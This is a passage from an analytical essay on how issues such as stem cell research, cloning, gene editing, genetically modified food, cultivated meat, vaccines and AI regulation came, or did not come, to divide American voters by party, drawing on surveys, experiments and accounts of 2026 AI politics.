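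The paper also found that party mattered most among better-educated people. College-educated Republicans and Democrats were already far apart in 2002, while those without degrees split only after the 2004 election, and never as widely. A degree added 0.27 to the difference between the parties.

These findings are compatible. The party coefficient of 0.29 is an average over a sample in which 72% had no degree. Combining it with the education result gives a party difference of roughly 0.2 among people without degrees and 0.5 among people with them, so party can be important for graduates and still have a modest influence overall. Education also strengthened the effect of scientific reservations, by 0.57. Graduates seem to have been better at applying their party loyalties or views of science to the issue.

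Party also had little left to explain because the model already included ideology and views on abortion, which account for much of the difference between Republicans and Democrats. A conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat who were otherwise alike would be about 0.75 units apart, compared with 0.29 for party alone.

The paper's further claim, that beliefs about science also outweighed religion, is weaker. Nisbet and Markowitz never added religion as a separate step, so the claim rests on comparing coefficients from scales of different lengths. An increase of one standard deviation on the reservations scale lowers support by about 0.25, and the same increase on the religious belief scale lowers it by about 0.26. The two effects are about equal even before counting church attendance. The reservations measure is also somewhat circular, because someone who thinks destroying embryos for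 research is wrong has an obvious reason to agree that science neglects moral values.

Still, the gap between optimists and pessimists about science was more stable than the gap between the parties. Optimists and pessimists were 27 points apart in both 2002 and 2010, while both groups became more supportive and the party gap grew. In 2002, a person's view of science was a decent guide to their opinion of stem cell research, but predicting the party gap of 2005 would have required knowing what Kerry was going to say.

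### Cloning: agreement without a law

Cloning raised the same question about embryos, and the same religious groups opposed it, but it produced almost no party gap. In Pew's 2002 survey, Americans opposed scientific experimentation on human cloning by 77% to 17%. Most opponents thought it was morally wrong, and far fewer objected only because they thought it was unsafe. Even secular Americans opposed it, by 56% to 33%. Gallup found that 7% of Americans considered human cloning acceptable in 2001 and 8% did in 2025.

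Congress nevertheless passed no ban. The House voted in 2001 and 2003 to outlaw all human cloning, but the Senate never agreed. Nearly everyone wanted to prohibit cloning babies, but they disagreed about research cloning, which makes a cloned embryo as a source of stem cells and never implants it in a womb. Opponents of abortion wanted to ban that too, supporters of stem cell research wanted to keep it legal, and each side in effect preferred no law to the other's version.

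Polls could not settle the question, because opinion on research cloning depended on how it was described. When a pollster described it as a search for cures, 59% thought it should be allowed, according to *Public opinion on medical technologies derived from stem cell research*. The National Right to Life Committee, an anti-abortion group, commissioned a survey that mentioned killing the embryos. In that survey, 69% wanted to ban all human cloning and 24% wanted to ban only cloning for reproduction, Baptist Press reported.

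Research cloning did not become a clear party issue either. Obama's 2009 expansion of federal stem cell funding excluded stem cells from cloned embryos, against the advice of scientists, and some liberals and feminists objected to research cloning for their own reasons. No prominent Democrat campaigned for it as Kerry had for stem cell research, so Democratic voters had little guidance from party leaders.

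### Human gene editing

Opinion on gene editing also divides by religion, especially when it involves testing on human embryos. Funk and Hefferon (2018), in *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies Depend on How It Would Be Used*, surveyed 2,537 adults. Among people with high religious commitment, 57% approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, compared with 82% of those with low commitment. When the question mentioned testing on human embryos, approval fell to 11% in the high-commitment group and 55% in the low-commitment group, and the gap grew from 25 points to 44. Such testing was acceptable to 11% of white evangelicals, 52% of people with no religion and 79% of atheists.

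A party gap exists as well, and it is about as wide as the one on stem cells. Renner, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Human Gene Editing*, surveyed 2,517 adults online in October 2025:

| Support federal funding for gene editing research | |
|---|---|
| Democrats | 54% |
| Independents | 37% |
| Republicans | 29% |
| Agnostics and atheists | 60% |
| Catholics | 41% |
| Protestants and other Christians | 32% |
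| High regard for science as an authority | 60% |
| Low regard for science as an authority | 20% |

No president has fought an election over gene editing, so something else must explain this gap of 25 points. Dislike of federal spending does not fully explain it, because the gap on industry funding was 21 points. The parties' different religious make-up must account for some of it. The widest gap in the table, 40 points, is between people with high and low regard for science, and Republicans now trust scientists much less than Democrats do. A new technology may therefore divide the parties without the kind of campaign that divided them over stem cells. Renner and colleagues report simple breakdowns without controls, so their figures cannot show how much each factor contributes.

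Support for a technology is also a poor predictor of support for regulating it. In a 2022 Pew Research Center report, 63% of Democrats worried more that government would not go far enough in regulating the editing of babies' genes to prevent disease, while 62% of Republicans worried more that it would go too far. In the later survey, Democrats were more favorable toward the research, and Republicans were more likely to call gene editing very risky.

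### What this route needed

The religious divide over stem cells became a party divide because the issue was linked to abortion, a national leader made a visible decision about it, and religious opponents were organized. The link to abortion meant that the two sides already existed. Cloning was also linked to abortion, so that link alone was not enough to create a party divide.

Bush's stem cell decision gave people a specific policy to support or oppose, but opinion divided along party lines only when the Democratic candidate ran against it. The party divide depended on two national leaders disagreeing openly, and no such disagreement existed over cloning babies.

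Religious organizations mattered because they had a core of people with firm views, even though many of their members disagreed with them. In December 2004, 63% of white Catholics favored the research despite the Vatican's objections. But in 2002, only 23% of those who put protecting embryos first could imagine changing their minds, compared with 46% of those who put research first. Of those who opposed funding, 37% named religious belief as their biggest influence, and the figure was 55% among white evangelicals. A Republican politician who backed the research therefore risked angering voters with settled views to please voters who mostly were not paying attention.

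## Genetically modified food: strong opposition in both parties

Many Americans still distrust genetically modified (GM) food, and Republicans and Democrats distrust it about equally. An English professor coined the word "Frankenfood" in a 1992 letter to the *New York Times*, and American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996. Most processed food in the United States now contains at least one GM ingredient. Activists have campaigned against GM food, voters have considered ballot measures on it, and it has had decades of bad publicity. But no presidential nominee has made it a major campaign issue, as John Kerry did with stem cell research in 2004.

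### Opinion by party

The 2014 Pew survey that found no party difference over the safety of GM food also found that 37% of adults thought the food was generally safe to eat and 57% thought it was unsafe (Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion About Food*). The sample included 737 Republicans and 959 Democrats, counting independents who lean toward a party (Agri-Pulse's *Pew survey* (2015)). Pew could have missed a party gap of about five points, but not one as large as the gap over stem cells.

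The table combines answers from that survey with answers from a 2016 survey of 1,480 adults, which Pew published as *The New Food Fights*.

| | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food is worse for health (2016) | 39% | 40% | 1 point |
| Care a great deal about GM food (2016) | 16% | 16% | 0 points |
| Organic produce is healthier (2016) | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Food grown with pesticides is safe (2014) | 39% | 23% | 16 points |

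Pew asked the same people about pesticides and about the safety of GM food, and found a party gap only on pesticides. The surveys could therefore detect a party divide over food.

Opinion on GM food changed even though it was similar in both parties. The share of Americans who thought GM food was worse for health rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018 (Pew Research Center's *Americans are narrowly divided over health effects of genetically modified foods*) and was 51% in October 2019 (Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020)). Many of these views were weakly held. In 2016, 26% of adults were unsure until Pew pressed them for a leaning. The lack of a party gap is therefore probably due more to a lack of clear party signals than to firm agreement.

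The public and scientists disagreed about the safety of GM food much more than Republicans and Democrats did. In 2014, 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science called GM food safe, compared with 37% of the public. In Pew's 2016 survey, only 14% of Americans thought almost all scientists agreed that GM food was safe, while 53% thought half or fewer did. Republicans and Democrats were equally doubtful that scientists understood the health effects, so the disagreement between scientists and the public did not divide the parties.

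Half of people who had heard a lot about GM food thought it was worse for health, compared with 20% of those who had heard nothing about it. But in the 2014 survey, 48% of people who knew more about science considered it safe, compared with 26% of those who knew less.

Two-thirds of Americans also favored labels on food with GM ingredients, even if they might not read them, according to an Associated Press-GfK poll reported by PBS News. In Pew's 2014 survey, half of adults said they always or sometimes looked for such labels, and Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to do so.

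### Is the opposition left-wing?

Opposition to GM food is about as common on the right as on the left, although commentators have often described it as the left's version of climate denial. In *Public opinion isn't always as polarized as you think* (2022), the statistician and political scientist Andrew Gelman found in Pew's 2016 data that about 40% of every party and ideological group thought the food was worse for health. *When Is A War on Science Partisan?*, by the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), a group that defends the teaching of evolution, reports that liberals and conservatives also gave almost identical answers to the General Social Survey's question on eating GM food.

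The claim is true of politicians and activists. Gelman quotes a 2014 Politico article reporting that California's Democratic Party endorsed Proposition 37, a 2012 ballot measure that would have required labels on GM food, while the state's Republican Party opposed it. Democrats also sponsored the vast majority of similar bills in other states, according to the article. California's voters narrowly rejected the measure.

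Yet Democratic voters did not become more hostile to GM food than Republican voters. NCSE reasons that groups such as Greenpeace either sway conservative Republicans as much as liberal Democrats or have little influence on opinion about GM food. The second explanation is much more plausible. Liberals' greater trust in scientists may also have offset their suspicion of agribusiness, but Drummond and Fischhoff controlled for trust and still found no significant link between ideology and willingness to eat GM food.

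Some of Gelman's readers objected that Pew asked only about health, while left-wing critics often care more about herbicides, patents and wildlife. The objection is fair, and a survey with broader questions addresses part of it.

### Ideology and conspiracy beliefs

Lewandowsky, Gignac and Oberauer (2013) surveyed Americans through an online panel in June 2012 for *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science*. They kept the 1,001 people who answered every question and passed an attention check. People rated statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Five were about GM food, including one about whether it had already damaged the environment. Others measured attitudes to climate science and childhood vaccines, conservatism, belief in free markets, and belief in conspiracies, such as that the moon landings were staged or that a secret group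 plans to rule the world.

The table shows how strongly each outlook was correlated with accepting each kind of science. Negative numbers mean that people who held the outlook more strongly were less accepting. A dagger marks results that were not statistically significant.

| | Conservatism | Belief in free markets | Belief in conspiracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate science | −0.730 | −0.674 | −0.089 |
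| Childhood vaccines | 0.052 † | −0.038 † | −0.521 |
| GM food | 0.004 † | 0.091 | −0.129 |

Conservatism accounts for about 53% of the variation in views on climate science and almost none of the variation in views on GM food (these shares are squared correlations).

Lewandowsky and colleagues then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates all the relationships at once and corrects for measurement error in each set of questions. Removing the links from conservatism and free-market belief to GM food did not make the model fit significantly worse. On vaccines, free-market belief predicted rejection, while conservatism predicted acceptance. Because the same people tend to hold both outlooks, the raw correlations were near zero.

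The paper emphasizes that belief in conspiracies predicted rejection of all three kinds of science. The relationship was weak for GM food, where conspiracy belief explained less than 2% of the variation in attitudes, compared with 27% for vaccines. Conspiracy belief was also only slightly more common on the left in this sample (a correlation of −0.125 with conservatism), so it could not have made opposition to GM food much more common in one party than in the other.

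Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that conservatives reject findings that threaten the existing economic system, and that climate science poses this threat while GM food does not. The survey did not test this directly. They caution that the sample may have included too few people at the political extremes to detect opposition concentrated on the far left.

### Unnatural food and distrusted companies

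Many people feel that GM food is unnatural. In the 2012 survey, 52% agreed that it is dangerous to manipulate the natural genetic material of foods because so much is unknown, and 16% disagreed. In the NCSE article, Josh Rosenau argues that putting foreign DNA into food triggers disgust at impurity, a reaction that often shapes moral judgments.

Survey data on religion give this idea some support. In the 2006 General Social Survey, 38% of people who prayed at least daily said they would not eat GM food, compared with 18% of those who prayed less often. These figures are not adjusted for education or income.

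Rosenau also cites research showing that conservatives are more easily disgusted than liberals. If disgust fully explained opposition to GM food, conservatives would oppose it more than liberals do, but they don't. Conservatives may object more because the food seems impure and liberals more because they distrust big companies, leaving overall opposition equal. Gelman doubts that such a theory adds much when overall opposition is equal. Asking about each motive separately and comparing the answers by party would test the theory.

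Distrust of food companies is widespread. In 2016, no more than one in ten Americans had a lot of trust in food industry leaders to give accurate information about GM food's health effects, compared with 35% for scientists and 29% for small farm owners. Among the 16% who cared a great deal about GM food, half thought that researchers' desire to help industry influenced findings most of the time, compared with 22% of people who cared little.

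Unease about unnatural food has not always hurt sales. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) describes a British tomato paste that outsold its competitors in the summer of 1996, although the biotechnology firm Zeneca proudly labeled it as genetically altered. Genetically modified microbes also make most of the world's insulin, with little protest. Mohorčich concludes that a backlash is most likely when different worries reinforce each other, such as unnaturalness and corporate control of food. These cases fit that view but are too few to establish it.

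### Why the parties stayed out of it

American politicians had few occasions to take sides. Since 1986 the federal government has regulated GM products through existing agencies and laws, mostly judging the finished product rather than the method used to make it. Congress therefore did not need to pass a law setting up a regulatory system for GM food, and presidents of both parties supported the industry.

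Farming interests also made it risky for either party to oppose GM crops. More than 90% of American corn, soybeans, cotton and canola comes from GM seed, and both parties had senators from states that grow these crops. A Democratic presidential candidate who opposed them would have been attacking farmers in states the party needed.

Opponents could also win without politicians by pressing companies. Frito-Lay, Gerber and Heinz dropped GM ingredients in 1999. Fast-food and catering companies told farmers they feared campaigns over GM french fries, and the GM potato disappeared from the market. Shoppers could also avoid GM food on their own, which gave them less reason to demand that a party ban it. In 2016, 74% of those who cared deeply about the issue had bought food labeled GMO-free in the previous month.

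Congress took up GM labeling because Vermont's mandatory labeling law was due to take effect in July 2016 and food companies feared a different rule in every state. The House had passed a bill to block state labels in 2015, mostly with Republican votes, but the Senate did not agree. Pat Roberts of Kansas and Debbie Stabenow of Michigan, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate's agriculture committee, then negotiated a compromise. It required companies to disclose GM ingredients but let them do so with a code that shoppers scan with a phone.

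The companies got *preemption*, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. The bill passed the Senate by 63 votes to 30 and the House by 306 to 117, and President Obama signed it. Party leaders offered voters little choice on the issue, and the compromise removed the most obvious reason for another fight.

### Europe: a restrictive outcome

Public opinion did not have to divide by party for GM food to succeed in the United States or fail in Europe. Opposition rose in nearly every European country between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. The European Union stopped approving GM crops in 1998. It formally lifted the moratorium in 2004, but in 2018 European farmers could still legally grow only one GM crop, a type of corn.

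Mohorčich attributes the difference mainly to institutions and timing. European supermarkets were few and powerful, and they competed fiercely on quality. When the British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products, nearly every major rival followed, and suppliers and farmers had to adapt. The 1996 announcement that mad cow disease had spread to people had already damaged trust in food regulators. European law also treated genetic modification itself as a reason for extra scrutiny, so every new GM product faced a harder approval process. Campaigners helped sympathetic governments, such as Austria's and Denmark's, raise objections until the approval process stalled.

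Gelman looked for European figures on GM food by party and found none. Lewandowsky and colleagues reviewed research that linked opposition to GM food with the far right in some surveys and with the left in others. Where both sides of politics contain many opponents, either a strict or a permissive rule can survive a change of government.

### Cultivated meat breaks the pattern

Food technology has since entered party politics through cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells without slaughter. Florida banned its sale in May 2024, and Alabama soon followed. By the end of 2025, seven states had enacted bans or temporary moratoriums, all under Republican governors. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that federal meat inspection law does not preempt Florida's ban, according to Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026).

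The most important difference from GM crops is that cultivated meat competes with ranchers, whereas seed companies sold GM crops to farmers. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, defended the state's ban as protection for the beef industry and an answer to the "global elite". Democrats had reasons to view cultivated meat more favorably, especially its promised environmental benefits. Some ranchers also oppose the bans, as Scott-Reid (2025) reported in *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading, but Some Ranchers Are Speaking Out*.

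Public opinion leaned the same way as the politicians before any state acted. *Attitudes to in vitro meat*, a 2017 survey, found that each step toward the conservative end of the political scale was associated with about 14% lower odds of being willing to eat lab-grown meat regularly, though the result was barely statistically significant. Morning Consult's *Lab-Grown Meat Faces a Culture Clash on the Road to Mainstream Success* (2024) polled 2,201 adults a month after DeSantis signed Florida's ban and found Democrats far more positive than Republicans. The poll cannot show how much of that difference the ban created.

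Support for restricting lab-grown meat divides the parties much less. In a 2024 poll by an advocacy group, 62% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favored restricting sales, according to Drovers' *Legislation Restricting Sales of Lab-Grown Meat Has Strong Bipartisan Support*. The group's wording may have affected the result, but an experiment also suggests that supporting a ban does candidates little harm. In Faunalytics' *Political Animals?* (2025), voters chose between invented candidates whose positions varied. Candidates who promised to ban "lab-grown meat" won 54% of the vote overall and 62% among conservatives. Overall, they did not do reliably better than candidates who proposed no change to food policy.

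Democratic politicians have taken a middle position by supporting labeling. In June 2026 Arizona's Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, signed a law requiring packages to disclose when meat came from cultivated cells (Giddens (2026), in *Hobbs signs 'Groseta Act'*).

### "Make America Healthy Again"

The "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) movement, led by Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has brought suspicion of food companies into the Republican coalition. Republican-led states have restricted food additives, KFF Health News reports. KFF (2026), a health policy research group, describes an April 2026 poll of 1,343 adults in which 41% supported MAHA. Two-thirds of them were Republicans or leaned Republican.

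The movement's supporters are mostly Republican, but its food policies are popular in both parties. KFF found that 75% of adults thought the government regulated chemical additives too little and 64% thought the same of agricultural pesticides, with majorities in both parties. When KFF mentioned that tougher rules could raise food prices, the figures fell to 62% and 52%. In a May 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters, 44% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans named large food corporations among those most to blame for unsafe food (Cousens, 2026, *Americans Are Split on How Safe our Food Is*).

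These polls were about additives and pesticides rather than genetic modification, so they are only indirect evidence about GM food. But they make it unlikely that MAHA has turned suspicion of the food industry into a Republican cause that Democrats reject. When KFF asked voters which party they trusted more to keep food additives and pesticides safe, 31% chose the Democrats, 27% the Republicans and 31% neither.

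## How party leaders and interest groups sort an issue: vaccines and early AI bills

Stem cells divided the parties after two presidential candidates publicly disagreed about them, but candidates had no such dispute over GM food. Vaccines took longer than stem cells to divide the parties. Most American children had been getting vaccinated for decades before Republicans and Democrats disagreed about whether schools should require it.

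### How a party signal changes opinion

A party signal moves a voter only if the voter hears it, recognizes which side it came from and accepts it. The political scientist John Zaller described a similar sequence in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people resist a message that conflicts with their outlook only if they know enough about politics to notice the conflict.

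Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of each party supports a rule requiring AI companies to test their models. Democratic leaders then come out for the rule and Republican leaders against it. If 40% of each party's voters hear their own leaders, and a quarter of those change their minds, the share that moves is:

0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

Democratic support rises by 10 points, Republican support falls by 10, and a gap of 20 points opens. Other combinations of signals give different results:

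| Leaders' positions | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Democrats for, Republicans against | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Both for | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Democrats for, Republicans evenly split | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

When the two parties' leaders agree, overall support grows but the gap between their voters does not. When one party's leaders are split, their signals cancel out and only the other party's voters change their views.

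The example assumes a strong response. Half of the Democrats who heard their leaders already supported the rule, so the leaders had to persuade half of the rest. The Danish voters who followed their parties on benefit cuts moved even further, but after an unusually abrupt reversal.

Voters also differ in how likely they are to hear the opposed signals. If 60% of graduates and 30% of other people hear them, and a quarter of those who do move toward their own party's position, the gap between the parties widens by 30 points among graduates and 15 among everyone else. Graduates would therefore be more divided by party even if they were no more loyal to their parties than other voters, which is one explanation for the education pattern on stem cells.

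### Vaccines before 2020

The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes most cervical cancers, set off an early dispute. Regulators approved it in 2006, and in February 2007 the Republican governor of Texas, Rick Perry, ordered that girls entering sixth grade receive it unless their parents opted out. Religious conservatives thought a mandate would imply approval of teenage sex. Others objected to the state overriding parents, or to the influence of Merck, the manufacturer, whose lobbyists included Perry's former chief of staff. The Texas legislature overturned the order within months, with support from both parties.

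The issue came back in a 2011 Republican presidential debate, when Michele Bachmann attacked Perry over the order. Republicans were the most prominent people on both sides, so voters could not use party to tell which side was theirs.

People could still use other clues to tell who was on their side. For *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2010), Dan Kahan and colleagues showed Americans arguments about the vaccine from invented experts whose looks and publications suggested particular cultural values. People divided more when an expert who seemed to share their values took the expected position, and less when the experts swapped sides. The study measured cultural outlook rather than party, but it isolates the step in which people recognize a source as being on their side.

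Childhood vaccines in general produced only modest party gaps in this period. These figures come from the Pew Research Center:

| Children should have to be vaccinated | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 71% | 71% | 0 points |
| 2014 | 76% | 65% | 11 points |
| 2019 | 86% | 79% | 7 points |
| 2023 | 85% | 57% | 28 points |

The 2009 and 2014 surveys asked whether vaccination should be required or left to parents, while the later two asked about attending public school, so comparisons are most reliable within each pair.

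Voters had already seen some party signals on vaccines. In 2015 California ended school vaccine exemptions based on personal belief, mostly with Democratic votes. That September, Donald Trump linked childhood vaccines to autism in a Republican primary debate. Yet in 2019 nearly four in five Republicans supported school vaccine requirements. Neither party had regularly used vaccines to attack the other, so most voters probably never heard a clear signal.

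### COVID-19

Pew also tracked whether people would get a COVID-19 vaccine, or had already done so:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020, would get it | 79% | 65% | 14 points |
| September 2020, would get it | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| November 2020, would get it | 69% | 50% | 19 points |
| February 2021, had or would get it | 83% | 56% | 27 points |
| August 2021, had at least one dose | 86% | 60% | 26 points |

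In the autumn of 2020, Trump was promising a vaccine quickly, and Kamala Harris said she would not take one on Trump's word alone. Willingness to be vaccinated fell by the same amount in both parties between May and September. It recovered after the election, when trial results arrived and Joe Biden prepared to take over the program. From September to February, it rose 25 points among Democrats and 12 among Republicans. As with stem cells, most of the shift that opened the gap was among Democrats.

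Opinion on school vaccine requirements followed a different course, because Republicans were the ones who changed their views. In a Pew survey in the autumn of 2025, only about half of Republicans still favored the requirements. In Gallup polls, the share of Republicans who called it extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children also fell, from 52% in 2019 to 26% in 2024, while the Democratic share slipped from 67% to 63%.

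### Did leaders cause the divide?

Experimental evidence shows that Republican leaders could change Republicans' minds about getting vaccinated. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021), Sophia Pink and colleagues tested endorsements of the COVID-19 vaccine on unvaccinated Republicans. Those who saw Republican politicians endorse it were about 6% more inclined to get vaccinated than those who saw neutral material, and 7% more than those who saw Democrats endorse it.

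The second experiment measured actual vaccinations. In about 1,000 randomly chosen counties, Bradley Larsen and colleagues ran an online advertisement that showed Trump recommending the vaccine (*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, 2023). The advertisement led to about 103 more vaccinations in the average county that received it, at a cost of roughly $1 each. The effect was small, as one would expect from a single short advertisement in late 2021, when most people had made up their minds.

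In Canada, by comparison, party leaders agreed early in the COVID-19 pandemic that the virus was serious, and *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* found little sign of a party divide among voters.

Other evidence suggests that leaders were following their voters. The 14-point gap of May 2020 appeared before there was a vaccine, while a Republican president was pushing for one. *COVID-19 and vaccine hesitancy* (2021), by Ariel Fridman, Rachel Gershon and Ayelet Gneezy, tracked about 1,000 Americans from March to August 2020. Republicans became less favorable to a future COVID-19 vaccine and to ordinary flu shots, while Democrats' views did not change. When Trump recommended the vaccine at an Alabama rally in August 2021, parts of the crowd booed.

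The timing on childhood vaccines supports the same conclusion. Most of the fall in Republican support for school vaccine requirements had happened by 2023. That was before Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in 2025, and before Florida's Republican leaders announced a plan that September to end all school vaccine requirements.

The most likely explanation combines the two. Distrust of health authorities made Republican voters more receptive to doubts about vaccines, and the fight over Biden's 2021 vaccine rules for employers tied those doubts to the Republican Party. By then Trump could not undo the link, because Republican voters heard his support for vaccines but did not accept it. Leaders have much more influence on an issue before voters have settled on a view.

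### State bills on AI, 2019 to 2022

Legislators send many of these signals. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (January 2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined how legislators first handled AI. They emailed all 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all legislators. Only about 43 Democrats answered, so only large differences between the parties are reliable.

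The two parties agreed on the general problem. About 65% of legislators preferred to start regulating AI now rather than wait, with no significant party difference. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about methods. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight, and 38% chose formal government regulation, compared with 67% of Democrats. Support for building up the government's expertise in AI was also 31 points lower among Republicans. Views of particular uses split along familiar party lines. For example, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits.

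Jacobson and colleagues then traced four cases through hearings, testimony and votes. One of them, in Illinois, covers two bills.

| Bill | What it did | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to public inspection the software that rates defendants' risk before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers notify applicants and get consent before AI reviewed their video interviews | Support from both parties |
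| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers that let AI alone choose interviewees report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Republicans divided |

A *partisan trigger* is a feature of a policy debate that sets off existing party loyalties. The study identifies four.

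How a bill defines the problem can trigger a party split. Idaho's bill originally required proof that the software was free of racial bias. When opponents disputed that such bias existed, the bill's Republican sponsor argued that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The legislature dropped the bias requirement and unanimously passed the remaining transparency rule. In Colorado, the insurance debate stayed on racial discrimination and ended in a party-line vote.

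The choice of policy tool can also affect how the parties divide. Illinois Republicans accepted a duty to tell applicants about AI, but some balked at reporting data on race, even though the reporting rule had no enforcement provisions.

Who takes part in the debate also matters. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed Colorado's insurance bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. A year later six academics backed the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, from a security trade association and the developer Clearview AI. In Idaho the bail bond industry, which the software threatened, pushed for regulation, and the head of its trade association helped draft the bill.

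The fourth trigger is the policy area where the debate takes place. Policing, insurance and education each have their own committees, lobbyists and usual arguments, and political scientists call each such area a policy subsystem. *Subsystem shopping* means choosing the area where a proposal will meet the least opposition. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which kept the debate from becoming another argument about crime. In Idaho, supporters presented risk software as an example of government using technology carelessly. A civil liberties lawyer also won over some doubters there by describing a lawsuit over automated Medicaid decisions.

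Jacobson and colleagues give several reasons why these opportunities for bipartisan agreement narrowed. Debates about AI became tied to subjects the parties already fought over, AI companies got better at lobbying, and legislators moved from light rules to stronger ones. Some of the early agreement had also been shallow, since Democrats saw a notice requirement as a first step, while Republicans may have seen it as a way to prevent stricter rules.

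Four cases cannot show which trigger matters most, because the successful and divisive bills differed in several ways at once. The tool explanation is the weakest on this evidence, because Colorado's pause on facial recognition was a tougher measure than its insurance rule yet won more Republican votes. The study also includes only bills that passed, so any trigger that defeated a bill would not appear in it. None of these bills dealt with frontier AI. A rule about dangerous capabilities may avoid the argument over racial bias, but it would still raise the one over the size of government.

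### Signals from Washington

Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI soon after returning to office in 2025, then moved to limit state AI laws. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order signed on December 11, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws and directed advisers to draft a federal law preempting state ones. The draft could not preempt state laws on child safety or on states' own use of AI.

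The order used several of the triggers from the state cases. It criticized cumbersome regulation and claimed that states were forcing "ideological bias" into models, citing a newer Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. This gave Republican voters familiar reasons to oppose state AI laws in general, although laws on bias have little in common with laws on catastrophic risk.

By September 2026 the signals were much stronger, and those from Republicans conflicted. Trump called AI's dangers a "hoax", but more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously (Raw Story, *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*, 2026). Senate majority leader John Thune said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026). Republican Senator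 Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, both called for more oversight (Hale, *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*, 2026).

On September 29 Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page pact, the companies agree to police themselves through four levels of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board supervision. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning no law enforces it. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the pact only a start (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution"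 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the event, promised no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

The accord makes the Republican signal harder to interpret. Trump had dismissed the danger but was now endorsing outside audits, so a Republican voter could favor auditing AI companies and still side with him, but would have less reason to favor a law requiring audits.

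Democrats have been more consistent about wanting rules, though they disagree over which ones. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that in June 2026 some were working with Republicans on a compromise while others wanted sweeping regulation, and that a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft. Some House Democrats later asked Johnson to delay a recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. These positions resemble the last row of the invented table, with one party mostly in favor and the other split.

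### The 2026 midterms

Interest groups tried to shape those positions with money. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Both networks have separate arms for Republicans and Democrats, so that neither cause is tied to one party.

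*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Democratic voters were not choosing between supporters and opponents of regulation.

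The networks then largely avoided close races. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular AI had become. One exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, who nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline," won the race.

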